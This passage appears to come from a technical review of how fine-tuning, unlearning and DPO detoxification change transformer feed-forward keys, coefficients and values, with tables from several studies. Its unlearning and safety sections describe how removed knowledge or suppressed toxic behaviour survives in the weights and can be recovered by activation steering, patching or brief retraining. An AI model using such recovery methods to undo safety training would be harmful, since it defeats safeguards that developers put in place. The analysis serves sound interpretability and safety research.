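Fine-tuning can test keys and values on a larger scale than single edits. Researchers train a model on thousands of ordinary examples with either the keys or the values frozen, then measure what the model learns and forgets. Most results favour training the keys. However, most of the training taught skills and answer formats, and in the experiment that counted new facts, the keys had twice as many trainable weights as the values.

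### LoRA on one matrix at a time

In the second half of their study, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA, which freezes a matrix and trains a small addition to it. This addition is a product $BA$ times a fixed scaling factor, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, with $r$ being the rank. In Llama 2 7B the gate, up and down matrices each have 4,096 × 11,008 weights, so at rank 8 each needs $8 \times (4096 + 11008) = 120{,}832$ trainable parameters per layer, or about 3.9 million over 32 layers. The experiment therefore compares single key and value matrices with the same number of trainable parameters.

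Qiu and colleagues ran two tests. In one, they trained the model on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with suitable responses, and tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. In the other, they trained it on six tasks at once, with at most 5,000 examples of each, and tested it on all six. They took the hyperparameters from existing code and changed only where the LoRA weights were placed. The scores are percentages.

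| Test | Down (values), rank 8 | Gate (keys), rank 8 | Up (keys), rank 8 | Down (values), rank 16 | Gate (keys), rank 16 | Up (keys), rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.28 | 46.79 | 46.99 | 46.75 | 46.91 | 47.02 |
| BoolQ | 60.70 | 69.00 | 74.10 | 67.80 | 71.40 | 72.60 |
| CB | 53.57 | 64.29 | 58.93 | 41.07 | 55.36 | 62.50 |
| 20-news | 67.40 | 55.30 | 56.80 | 54.40 | 57.00 | 66.70 |
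| RACE | 60.90 | 63.40 | 62.50 | 62.70 | 62.90 | 61.60 |
| COPA | 82.00 | 79.00 | 79.00 | 71.00 | 79.00 | 81.00 |
| QNLI | 53.50 | 77.80 | 78.40 | 61.90 | 76.60 | 64.70 |
| Six-task average | 63.01 | 68.13 | 68.29 | 59.81 | 67.04 | 68.18 |

The MMLU scores differ by less than one point, which is too little to favour either side. At rank 8, the up matrix's six-task average is 5.28 points higher than the down matrix's, but 4.15 of those points come from QNLI, in which the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The up matrix scored 24.9 points higher on that task. Without QNLI, the averages would be 64.9 for down, 66.2 for gate and 66.3 for up. About half of the correct answers in QNLI are "yes", so the down matrix's 53.5% means that the model barely learned the task in that run.

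Two of the test sets also seem to be very small. The CB scores in the table are all multiples of 1/56 and the COPA scores are whole percentages, which suggests that CB has 56 questions and COPA has 100. If so, the up matrix's 5.36-point lead on CB at rank 8 and the down matrix's 3-point lead on COPA are each a difference of three questions.

The results also change a lot with the rank. On 20-news, where the task is to identify a news text's topic, training the down matrix scored 10.6 points higher than training the up matrix at rank 8, but 12.3 points lower at rank 16. A rank-16 addition can represent any change that a rank-8 addition can, yet doubling the rank lowered the down matrix's average by 3.2 points. Also applying LoRA to two of the attention matrices lowered the rank-8 averages for all three feed-forward matrices. Qiu and colleagues report one score per setting and no spread over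 repeated runs, so it is hard to say how much of this variation is due to chance in training.

Even so, training the keys (gate or up) gave a higher average score than training the values (down) in all twelve comparisons, and it still does with QNLI left out. The comparisons covered rank 8, rank 8 with the attention matrices added, and rank 16, each on the original model and on a version with its weights rounded to 4 bits. They share the same data and code, so they are weaker evidence than twelve independent tests. COPA also contributed more than any other task to the largest lead, 62.19 for up against 51.02 for down in the 4-bit model. COPA offers two choices per question, and the down matrix scored 34%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Many of its answers may have been in a form that the scoring did not accept.

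LoRA itself may also favour the keys. If the trained addition is to the down matrix, and $c(x)$ is the activation vector for an input $x$, the layer's output changes by

$$(c(x)\, B)\, A$$

(leaving out the scaling factor). This is always a combination of the $r$ rows of $A$. At rank 8, every change to the layer's output, for every possible input, has to lie within the same eight directions. An addition to the up matrix changes the output by

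$$\left( \mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot K_{\text{gate}}^{\top}) \otimes (x B A) \right) \cdot V_{\text{down}}$$

The gate term differs for each input and rescales each cell separately, so over many inputs the output can move in far more than eight directions. The extra directions might help when six tasks with different answer formats share one small LoRA update. They would not help when a researcher trains the whole matrix, so the advantage of training keys under LoRA may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning.

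### New facts in Qwen2.5

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained whole matrices and counted new facts directly. They wanted to know why, after fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts, models get questions wrong that they used to answer correctly.

They first asked Qwen2.5-1.5B each question, such as "What is the capital of France?", 20 times, with different example questions in the prompt each time. They called a fact highly known if the model always answered correctly and unknown if it never did, and discarded everything in between. They then trained the model on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. The known facts mainly teach the model the question format, since it already has the answers. Accuracy on the unknown facts shows how many new facts it learned, and accuracy on a further set of highly known facts kept out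 of training shows how much it forgot.

| Trained part | New facts learned | Known facts in training | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.010 | 0.946 | 0.931 |
| Down (values) | 0.086 | 0.956 | 0.918 |
| Gate and up (keys) | 0.242 | 0.977 | 0.883 |
| Whole feed-forward layer | 0.941 | 0.997 | 0.782 |
| Whole model | 0.946 | 0.990 | 0.780 |
| Whole model, known facts only | – | 0.999 | 0.958 |

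Training only the keys taught the model about 1,900 of the 8,000 new facts, and training only the values taught it about 700. Training both taught it about 7,500, nearly three times the sum of the separate results.

One reason could be that accuracy has a threshold. A fact counts as learned only when the right answer comes out on top, so two changes that each fall short can succeed together. Another is that a cell contributes its coefficient times its value, and the product grows faster when both factors change:

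$$(c + \Delta c)(v + \Delta v) - cv = \Delta c\, v + c\, \Delta v + \Delta c\, \Delta v$$

Suppose a cell has a coefficient of 1, its value adds 1 to the right answer's score, and that answer scores highest once the cell's contribution exceeds 3. Doubling either the coefficient or the value raises the contribution only to 2, but doubling both raises it to 4, which is enough. Keys and values also speed up each other's learning. The gradient step on a value is proportional to the cell's coefficient, so a key change that activates the cell more strongly makes its value learn faster. Kaplan and colleagues do not test any of these explanations.

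The low figure for the values is more likely due to slow learning under these settings than to an inability to store the facts. Yang and colleagues got a single down matrix of Llama 3 to learn 3,000 zsRE edits with 98.97% reliability, and Kaplan and colleagues trained the down matrices in all 28 layers of their model, about 385 million weights, for 8,000 facts. But Kaplan and colleagues used one setup for every part, and a learning rate that suits the whole model could be too low for training the down matrices alone. Learning curves for the down matrices at several learning rates would show whether this is the cause.

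They suggest that the gate and up matrices learned more because that pathway writes facts into the residual stream. But in the usual interpretation of a gated layer, the down matrix writes to the residual stream, and the gate and up matrices only set how strongly each value contributes. The result is therefore better evidence that changing the coefficients can teach a model facts than that the keys contain those facts.

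### More learning and more forgetting

The model kept more of its old facts when Kaplan and colleagues trained the values (0.918) than when they trained the keys (0.883), but it also learned fewer new ones. They conclude that forgetting depends on how much new factual content the model learns, whichever weights they train.

That seems broadly right for the feed-forward layer, but the table cannot show whether training keys or values causes less forgetting per fact learned, because the result depends on the baseline. One possible baseline is the 0.958 held-out accuracy of the model trained only on known facts. Relative to that, training the keys lowered held-out accuracy by 7.5 points for 24.2 points of new learning, or 0.31 per point. Training the values lowered it by 4.0 points for 8.6, or 0.47 per point, so the keys look better. The other sensible baseline is the 0.931 of the attention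 run, which was trained on the new facts but learned almost none of them. Relative to that, the losses are 0.20 per point for keys and 0.15 for values, so the values look better.

Forgetting is also less closely tied to learning than Kaplan and colleagues say. They report that held-out accuracy fell steadily as the model learned more new facts, in every configuration. But when they trained only the query matrix or only the value matrix of the attention layers, held-out accuracy was 0.901, lower than when they trained the down matrix, even though the model learned under 1% of the new facts. These two runs also had the lowest accuracy on the known training facts (0.912 and 0.920), so the models may have been worse at the question format itself.

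A different training objective weakens the link much further. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts for one epoch and saved a copy. They then trained it on all the facts while penalising output probabilities that differed from the copy's. With this method, called self-distillation, held-out accuracy fell by about 2 points from its peak, compared with about 15 in ordinary fine-tuning, and the model learned almost as many new facts. Penalties on the weights worked much less well. In a separate experiment, forgetting depended on how closely the new names resembled familiar ones. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from changes to the model's outputs and representations, and freezing some weights is only one way to limit those changes.

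The breakdown by matrix covers only the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the main fine-tuning experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and found the same pattern of learning followed by forgetting. In the same appendix, they write that training the whole attention block was not enough to prevent forgetting, which conflicts with the 0.931 in their table for the small model. The difference between training the gate and up matrices and training the down matrix may not be the same in larger models.

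### New skills in models that read images

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, obtained the most striking result in favour of training keys. Two of them also worked on the Kaplan study, so the studies are not entirely independent. The team used models that answer questions about images. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts these to the right size for an ordinary language model, which processes them together with the text.

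The experiments trained each model on five skills in sequence: identifying birds, counting objects, answering medical questions, reading text in images, and telling the time from clocks. Learning is the gain on each skill just after training on it, averaged over the five skills. Forgetting is the change in the average score on eight other benchmarks after training on all five skills. Figures below are in percentage points, and those for LLaVA-OneVision are averages over three orders of the skills.

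| Trained part | LLaVA-OneVision: learning | other tasks | LLaVA-NeXT: learning | other tasks | Qwen2.5-VL: learning | other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | +24.9 | −0.6 | +28.3 | −7.7 | +16.1 | +0.6 |
| Gate and up | +30.5 | −2.1 | +28.0 | −8.7 | +16.8 | −4.6 |
| Whole feed-forward layer | +31.1 | −15.7 | +34.9 | −16.3 | +17.7 | −10.9 |
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 | +36.2 | −35.9 | +16.8 | −24.6 |

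In LLaVA-OneVision, freezing the down matrix lowered learning by only 0.6 points compared with training the whole feed-forward layer, and it prevented most of the forgetting. The result for Qwen2.5-VL is similar but weaker. In LLaVA-NeXT, freezing the down matrix halved the forgetting but lowered learning by 6.9 points, so part of the benefit may come from learning less.

Zhu and colleagues found that training gate and up is safer than training all three matrices. They did not train the down matrix alone, which might also have reduced forgetting, so their experiment doesn't show that changing keys is better than changing values. In the Kaplan study, training either side alone did less damage than training both, and training only the down matrix did the least.

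The size of the benefit also depends heavily on the order of the skills. In the default order, which ends with clocks, training the whole feed-forward layer of LLaVA-OneVision lowered the other benchmarks by only 3.6 points, and training gate and up lowered them by 0.2. Since the averages across all three orders were 15.7 and 2.1, the losses in the other two must have averaged about 22 and 3 points. This gap is probably too large to be explained only by the fact that one of those orders ends with counting. When Zhu and colleagues trained the feed-forward layer on one skill at a time, counting lowered the other benchmarks by 4.0 points and clocks by 3.1.

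### The number probe

Zhu and colleagues suspected that much of this forgetting was really a change in how the models answer. In the counting data, every answer has the form "There are [number] [objects]". A model can score well by making sentences of this form more likely even in answers to unrelated questions.

To measure this, they had the model describe 100 images unrelated to counting. At each position in a description, they recorded the highest probability the model gave to any of 38 number tokens, such as "2" or "three". They averaged these probabilities over each description and then over all the images. A three-token description with maximum number probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.60 would score 0.21.

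Training the whole feed-forward layer or the whole language model on counting raised the score sharply, while training attention barely changed it. Across checkpoints and methods, a higher score was associated with lower performance on the other benchmarks (a rank correlation of −0.84). The models' answers show the same pattern. When asked to describe a pair of knitted boots, the model with the retrained feed-forward layer wrote "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange."

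Some of the lost performance came back without further training on the lost tasks. When Zhu and colleagues trained the whole language model, its average on the other benchmarks fell from 76.3% to 66.4% after the counting task, then rose to 74.3% after the medical questions, while the number score fell. Learning to answer questions about pathology images would hardly restore erased knowledge, so most of this loss must have been a change in the form of the answers.

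Zhu and colleagues predicted that freezing the down matrix would limit the shift towards the new answer format, because that matrix writes directly into the residual stream. They made this prediction before running the experiment, which makes the result more convincing than if they had explained it only afterwards. They also projected each layer's change in output onto the vocabulary, and found much smaller changes in the late feed-forward layers when they froze the down matrix.

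However, freezing the down matrix does not rule out such a shift. The model already has values that promote number words, and retrained keys could activate them for every image. Freezing other weights can also help. Most of the change in the outputs came from the last four or five of the 28 layers. When Zhu and colleagues trained all the weights in the first 23 layers of the language model and froze the last five, the model learned about as much as with full training and avoided much of the forgetting. That run changed many values, but only in earlier layers, so the depth of the trained weights may matter as much as whether they are keys or values.

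### Training copies of existing cells

Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026), in *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, enlarged the feed-forward layers before training. They gave each cell a twin with the same key and halved both cells' values, so that together the two contribute what the original cell did. In the small layer from the earlier examples, with keys $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ and values $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, this produces two cells with the value $(0.5, 0)$ and two with $(0, 0.5)$. The input $(1,0)$ still gives the output $(1,1)$.

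Adila and colleagues then trained the larger model in one of two ways. The default method trains the keys and values of the new cells and freezes the original cells. G-Train trains all the keys, old and new, and freezes all the values. They chose G-Train for mathematics because they took earlier work to show that facts are stored in the down matrix. They did not test this assumption or try training only the values.

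Adila and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B on translation, textual entailment (deciding whether one statement follows from another), science questions and mathematics problems. They measured forgetting with WinoGrande, a two-choice test of common sense. Ordinary fine-tuning on translation or entailment reduced WinoGrande accuracy to nearly zero. The default version kept it almost unchanged and learned the new tasks about as well as ordinary fine-tuning did. On mathematics, G-Train learned more than the default version, but its WinoGrande accuracy gradually declined as the researchers expanded more layers, while the default version's accuracy stayed within about 2 points of its original level.

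In this comparison, freezing every value protected the model slightly less well than freezing the original cells. But the two versions also train different keys, so the result does not isolate the effect of the values.

Freezing the original cells does not guarantee that old answers stay the same either. If training changes a new value in the small layer from $(0, 0.5)$ to $(0, 2.5)$, the output for $(1,0)$ becomes $(1,3)$, even though the original cells stay frozen. Adila and colleagues observed the protection in experiments, but it does not follow from the design.

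The collapse on WinoGrande also looks more like a change of answer format than a loss of knowledge. Guessing between two options would be right about half the time. Adila and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly, so a score near zero probably means the model had stopped answering in the required form. Zhu and colleagues found the same kind of failure after training on counting.

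### Unequal sizes

Gate and up together have twice as many weights as down, which alone could explain why the model learned more from training the keys in the Kaplan study. Qwen2.5 learned 8.6% of the new facts when only the down matrices were trained and 94.1% when all three kinds of matrix were trained. If learning rose linearly with the number of trainable weights, training two kinds would teach it about 51%, but training gate and up taught it only 24.2%. The 51% estimate is crude, because going from two kinds to three also means training keys and values together. Still, the result gives no reason to think that training a weight in the keys teaches the model more than training a weight in the values. Training gate alone and up alone would have given a fairer comparison.

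The number of trained weights is a less convincing explanation for the forgetting that Zhu and colleagues measured, because training fewer weights did not by itself prevent it. In LLaVA-OneVision, the gate and up matrices have 3.8 billion of the feed-forward layer's 5.7 billion weights. When Zhu and colleagues applied LoRA to the feed-forward layers instead, they trained only 0.5 billion. In the default order of skills, the average on the other benchmarks fell from 76.4% to 72.2% with LoRA, but only to 76.2% after training gate and up. The model also learned less with LoRA.

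Where the sizes are equal, the evidence for keys is noisy. The LoRA experiments on Llama 2 favour the gate and up matrices, but they have the problems described above. *POME*, which rebalances the changes in one kind of matrix after fine-tuning, improved results most when applied to the up matrices in the two Llama models. In Gemma 2 9B, it worked best on the down matrices, raising the average on two mathematics tests from 59.2% to 60.9%, compared with 60.3% for up and 60.0% for gate.

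### Skills and facts

Learning a skill requires different changes to the feed-forward layer than learning a fact. A model learning QNLI has to answer "yes" or "no" in the right cases. It almost certainly already has values that promote both words, so it needs to learn when to use them, which a change to the keys can achieve. Counting and bird identification are similar, since the answers are numbers and letters. An advantage for keys on these tasks therefore does not show that keys are the better place to change a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

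Kaplan and colleagues trained their model on facts, but many of the answers came from a small, familiar set. Their four relations link places to countries, countries to capitals, and artworks to languages and to countries of origin. A model that has never learned which country a village belongs to has still seen "Greece" many thousands of times in training, and probably has values that promote it. Training the keys then only has to connect the village to those values. If the answers were invented names, the model would have no existing value for the whole name, though it could still build the name from familiar tokens. Training the values might work better for such facts. Comparing familiar and invented answers would show whether the keys' advantage depends on values the model already has.

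## What ordinary training changes: activations or stored values

Freezing part of a model shows what the remaining weights can learn, but ordinary training can change every weight. Researchers have therefore also compared models before and after unrestricted training to find which changes produce the new behaviour. Most of this work studies training meant to stop a model from doing something, such as answering questions about Harry Potter or swearing. In the main studies, the stored values changed very little, and the effect came mostly from changed coefficients. However, a coefficient can change even when its key does not, because the coefficient also depends on the input from earlier layers.

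### Restoring parts of a model after unlearning

Unlearning is training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied it in Llama 2 7B chat and OLMo 7B. For each model, they chose ten well-known concepts, such as Star Wars or diabetes, and took 6,000 passages about each from the kind of text the model had seen in pretraining.

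They used two training methods. Gradient Difference raises the model's loss on the chosen passages and penalises changes to its predictions on other text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one, and limits how far the model can move from a frozen copy of itself.

Hong and colleagues then tried to recover the old answers by restoring one component at a time, in five consecutive layers. They restored the values by copying the original second-layer weights back into the model (parameter restoration). They restored the coefficients by recording them as the original model ran on the same question, then substituting them during the unlearned model's run (activation patching). They patched the outputs of the attention layers in the same way.

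They measured success with a Knowledge Recovery Score. Let $L$ be the scores a model gives to all possible next tokens before softmax. Then

$$\mathrm{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(L_{\text{restored}}, L_{\text{original}})}{\mathrm{MSE}(L_{\text{unlearned}}, L_{\text{original}})}$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference, averaged over the next 30 tokens for ten questions about each concept. A score of 1 means that the restored model gives the same token scores as the original, and 0 means that the restoration achieved nothing. Suppose the original model gives two tokens the scores $(5, 1)$, the unlearned model gives $(1, 3)$ and the restored model gives $(3, 2)$. The mean squared difference falls from 10 to 2.5, so the recovery score is 0.75, although the restoration has closed only half of the gap.

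In the first experiment, restoring one component could also change the other two in later layers. A stricter version kept those two as they were in the unlearned model.

| Restored component | Score in the first experiment | Score with the other components held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Values, any layers | below 0.001 | very small |
| Attention outputs, late layers | above 0.4 | about 0.08 (Llama), 0.2 (OLMo) |
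| Coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | above 0.9 at the peak | – |

Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning changes how the model retrieves knowledge but leaves the knowledge in the values. The near-zero score for restoring values supports this less than it seems to, because restoring a value has no effect if training has reduced the cell's coefficient to zero, whether or not training also erased the value. Restoring the coefficients is more informative because it combines the original coefficients with the retrained values. This combination produced nearly the original token scores, so the values in the last layers must have kept most of their function.

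This does not show that the facts survived elsewhere in the model. In Llama 2 7B, each feed-forward layer has 11,008 coefficients per token, and the patched ones come from the original model, which can still produce the answer. By the last layers, that model may already have computed "Rowling" as the author of Harry Potter, and patching in its coefficients would then copy the answer into the unlearned model. The last values would only have to turn it into token scores. This test could still give a high recovery score if unlearning had erased the fact from a middle layer.

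Unlearning also affected other knowledge. Hong and colleagues trained both models with four methods and used word overlap to compare the answers before and after each pass over the data. As answers about the target concept moved away from the originals, so did answers to unrelated questions. They attribute this to the changed retrieval mechanism, but did not test whether unlearning that changed the values would have done less damage.

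### Changed keys and changed inputs

A cell's coefficient depends on the inner product of its key and its input. If training changes the key by $\Delta k_i$ and the input by $\Delta x$, the inner product changes by

$$\Delta k_i \cdot x + k_i \cdot \Delta x + \Delta k_i \cdot \Delta x$$

The first term comes from the changed key and the second from the changed input. The third is small if both changes are small. Activation patching replaces the coefficient that results from all three, so it cannot separate their contributions.

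In the small layer from the earlier examples, with keys $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, both coefficients are 1 for the input $(1,0)$. There are at least two ways to switch off the second cell:

- **Changed key.** The second key becomes $(0,-1)$. The input is still $(1,0)$, and the coefficients are now $(1,0)$.
- **Changed input.** Both keys stay as they were, but earlier layers now supply the input $(0.5, 0.5)$. The coefficients are again $(1,0)$.

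Patching in the original coefficients restores the original output in both cases, but restoring the original keys would restore it only in the first. Hong and colleagues restored the second-layer weights but not the first-layer weights, so their experiment does not show whether unlearning rewrote the keys.

Hong and colleagues' results suggest that changed inputs account for part of the effect. Restoring the attention outputs gave a score above 0.4 when later coefficients could respond, but only about 0.08 in Llama when those coefficients were held fixed. Most of the benefit therefore came through the coefficients. The keys were still the ones left by unlearning, but with better inputs they produced coefficients closer to the original ones. The rest of the change in the coefficients could come from changed keys or from other changes in earlier layers.

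A direct key edit, like those in the controlled comparisons of keys and values, therefore differs from what Hong and colleagues observed. Training only the first matrix of one layer leaves that layer's input unchanged, but ordinary training can change the input as well. Changing the input may affect other prompts differently from changing the matrix.

### Toxic values after preference training

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues traced a changed input to its source. They used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, less likely to produce toxic text, training it on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one toxic and one harmless.

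Before training, they looked for values that promote toxic language. They fitted a linear classifier, called a probe, to the residual stream in the last layer, and it distinguished toxic from harmless comments with 94% accuracy. They selected the 128 values that were closest in direction to the probe. When projected onto the vocabulary, many of these values had insults and swear words among their top tokens. Subtracting one of them from the final residual stream lowered the model's toxicity score on a set of difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

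DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, but every parameter vector in the model, including the keys and values of the toxic cells, still had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The coefficients of the toxic cells nevertheless fell. Lee and colleagues compared the residual streams of the two models at layer 19 and found a consistent shift away from the region in which a toxic key activates its cell. This change in the input corresponds to the term $k_i \cdot \Delta x$ in the formula above.

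Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 still differ by about 14% of that length, which could matter for a cell close to its activation threshold. But Lee and colleagues also report average norm differences below 0.00001, which suggests that the weights changed much less than that.

The shift in the residual stream seems to come from small changes to values in earlier layers. Most of these changes point in the opposite direction to the shift. Lee and colleagues explain that GPT-2 uses GELU, which gives most inactive cells a small negative coefficient, and multiplying a value by a negative coefficient reverses its direction. Suppose the shift is a vector $\delta$, a cell has a coefficient of −0.1, and training changes its value by $-0.001\,\delta$. This change adds $0.0001\,\delta$ to the residual stream, so 10,000 such cells together produce the whole shift.

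In this explanation, value edits in earlier layers produce what looks like a key edit in a later one. The toxic cell activates on fewer prompts, although neither its key nor its value has changed noticeably. Someone analyzing only that layer would find only changed coefficients and might miss the changed values in earlier layers that caused them.

The evidence for the cause is still indirect because it comes from comparing the direction of the shift with the directions in which the values changed. Copying the original values back into the earlier layers would test it, since the toxic cells should become active again if the proposed cause is right. Hong and colleagues ran a similar test for unlearning by restoring values in five layers. In their first experiment, the coefficients in later layers could still change in response, yet the restoration recovered almost nothing. If a change is spread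 thinly over all layers, recovery might require restoring more of them. But if the effects of separate layers simply added up, restoring five of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B should have recovered more than 0.001.

### Small changes in many cells

If DPO worked mainly by switching off toxic cells, lowering their coefficients alone should reproduce most of its effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this in four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. In each original model, they selected the 256 cells whose values aligned most closely with a toxicity probe, then set each cell's coefficient to its average after DPO without changing any weights.

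This achieved between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction that DPO had produced. The figures below are toxicity scores, and lower is better.

| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic cells patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

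The last column covers far more cells. Yang, Sondej and colleagues calculated how much each cell's contribution, $c_i v_i$, moved along the toxicity direction during DPO. Slightly more than half of all cells contributed less toxicity after DPO, and the others contributed more. The researchers divided the cells that contributed less into four groups, by whether the value pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether the original coefficient was positive or negative.

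Cells with negative coefficients can matter too. Suppose a value points towards toxicity and its coefficient falls from −0.10 to −0.12. The cell now subtracts slightly more toxicity than before. A search for active toxic cells would miss this change. Across the models, the average change in a cell's coefficient ranged from 0.66% in Llama to 16.71% in Mistral.

Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and achieved about 85% of DPO's reduction in Llama and 94% in Gemma. It is not surprising that patching sometimes did better, because Yang, Sondej and colleagues chose the cells after seeing what DPO did to them, and left out those whose contributions had moved in the toxic direction.

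A second experiment avoids this problem by not using the DPO-trained model. It changed the coefficients of 55% of the cells by 1%, raising or lowering each one depending on how the cell's value was aligned with toxicity. Llama's score fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO. However, an overlap measure of text quality fell from 0.225 to 0.196, while DPO lowered it only to 0.221. Tiny changes to many coefficients are therefore enough to change the behaviour, but DPO's changes damaged the text less.

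The values again had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their original versions. The patched models used the original values and reproduced most of DPO's effect, so value changes are not needed once the coefficients have changed. The value changes may still have caused the coefficient changes, as Lee and colleagues propose. Yang, Sondej and colleagues also report that the coefficient changes spread well beyond the toxic cells, but their patching does not show whether new keys or new inputs caused them.

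The toxicity findings have limited relevance to editing single facts. Toxicity behaves roughly like one direction in the residual stream, and half a million cells can each push slightly away from it. Replacing "Paris" with "Seattle" for one landmark requires a new answer for one subject, which the same small push on every prompt would not produce.

### Looking at the weights themselves

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) measured the change in the keys directly. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input combined a task with the material to apply it to. Some combinations counted as unsafe, and safety training taught the model to respond to these with a special empty token. They compared three training methods, including DPO and a form of unlearning, and ran similar measurements on Llama models.

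For the last two blocks, they subtracted the first-layer weights before safety training from those after it. The difference is the matrix of key changes $\Delta k_i$. Multiplying it by the layer's input gives the first term of the formula above, $\Delta k_i \cdot x$, for every cell. The effect was close to zero for safe inputs and clearly larger for unsafe ones. Training had therefore changed the keys selectively, and some cells had specialised in unsafe inputs.

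Jain and colleagues also found that the key changes mostly produce patterns of inner products that the original keys could not produce. This is partly because a layer with four times as many cells as input dimensions can produce patterns along only a quarter of the possible directions, so even a random change to its keys would fall mostly outside them. But ordinary fine-tuning, the baseline, had a much weaker effect, so this limit alone does not explain the result.

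Jain and colleagues then added the weight change to the original model in varying proportions. As the proportion grew, the activations for safe and unsafe inputs moved further apart, while behaviour on safe inputs stayed essentially the same. This is better evidence that the changed weights played a role than patched coefficients can provide. However, they did not compare the effects of the changed keys and the changed inputs, so both could have contributed. Their models also learned one response for all unsafe inputs, which is much simpler than learning a separate answer for each fact.

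Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025, *Dynamic Weight Grafting*) developed a way to study new facts by swapping weights instead of activations. They fine-tuned four models on invented facts about films, such as which actors had appeared together. They then ran the original model on a prompt, replacing selected weights with the fine-tuned ones at selected token positions. Patching an activation overwrites everything that earlier layers contributed to it, while swapping weights keeps the incoming residual stream and changes only what the chosen component does with it.

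Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer nearly matched the fully fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere except at these positions left accuracy near zero. To narrow down what happened at the last token in Gemma and Llama 3, Nief and colleagues compared a model that had learned the film facts in both directions with one that had learned only the task's form and the reverse of the tested facts. Most of the difference came from the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the model, together with the matrix that writes attention output into the residual stream.

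Changed weights in the late feed-forward layers and changed input from attention therefore both matter when a model learns new facts. In these experiments, Nief and colleagues swapped the feed-forward layer as a whole. Swapping its first and second matrices separately would show how much of the learning is in the keys and how much in the values. It would also be a natural follow-up to the unlearning experiment in which Hong and colleagues put the original first-layer weights back into the unlearned model.

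### Whether the old knowledge survives

Patched coefficients can carry the answer with them, so claims that unlearned facts remain in the model need other evidence. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) provide some in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*. They taught Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B facts about 200 invented authors, then used DPO to make the models reply that they did not know the answers for two of them. Afterward, the early layers represented the questions much as before, but the later layers had changed. Adding a single direction to the model's internal state as it ran recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma.

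There were 20 questions about each author, and one direction can hardly contain the separate answers to all 40, so the weights must still have supplied most of the recovered facts. The intervention changed only what later layers received, so the keys and values left by unlearning could still produce many of the answers when they got a suitable input. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related pattern in the prompts. The words in a question that used to determine the answer lost their influence when the model seemed to have forgotten the answer, but kept their influence when it still answered correctly.

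The Xiang study used invented authors, whom the models had learned about only in fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues worked with concepts from pretraining, and the two kinds of knowledge may behave differently. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, reports that unlearning removes pretrained knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge. Restoring the weights from before fine-tuning would remove fine-tuned facts completely and leave older knowledge intact, but no such earlier version exists for facts from pretraining.

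Retraining is another way to test for surviving knowledge. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, made models unlearn a set of facts, briefly retrained them on part of the set, and tested them on the rest. One dataset pairs random names with random birth years, so relearning some pairs gives no information about the others. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the facts, lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on this dataset from 99.3% to 23.5%. After retraining, accuracy on the pairs left out of retraining was 87.2%, so most of the facts must still have been in the weights.

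*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on unrelated data can restore an erased concept, and that the resulting weight changes are almost exactly opposite in direction to those that erased it.

Guo and colleagues think training can do more than hide knowledge. They believe that a few changed layers, which they call cover layers, suppress the answer and keep the training signal from reaching the knowledge in other layers. Their method therefore moves groups of layers from the unlearned model back into the original one, which has no cover layers, and continues the unlearning there. In the Llama model, this lowered accuracy on the birth years to 36.9%, and retraining raised it only to 43.9%. In Zephyr 7B, retraining raised accuracy from 26.8% to 47.1%, while ordinary Gradient Difference ended at 46.5%. More thorough removal by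 training seems possible, but the method's advantage depended on the model, and Guo and colleagues did not measure whether it changed the keys or the values.

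## Why edits to values miss paraphrases, interfere and fade

Training can suppress an answer while leaving the stored values almost unchanged, because the output also depends on the coefficients. The effect of a value edit depends on them too. ROME and MEMIT record a layer's activation vector (all its coefficients) at the end of the subject's name, then change the second matrix so that this vector produces the new answer. A prompt that produces a different vector may trigger only part of the change, or none. This dependence explains much of why value edits fail on rewordings, interfere with each other and disappear after further training.

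### How much of an edit reaches another prompt

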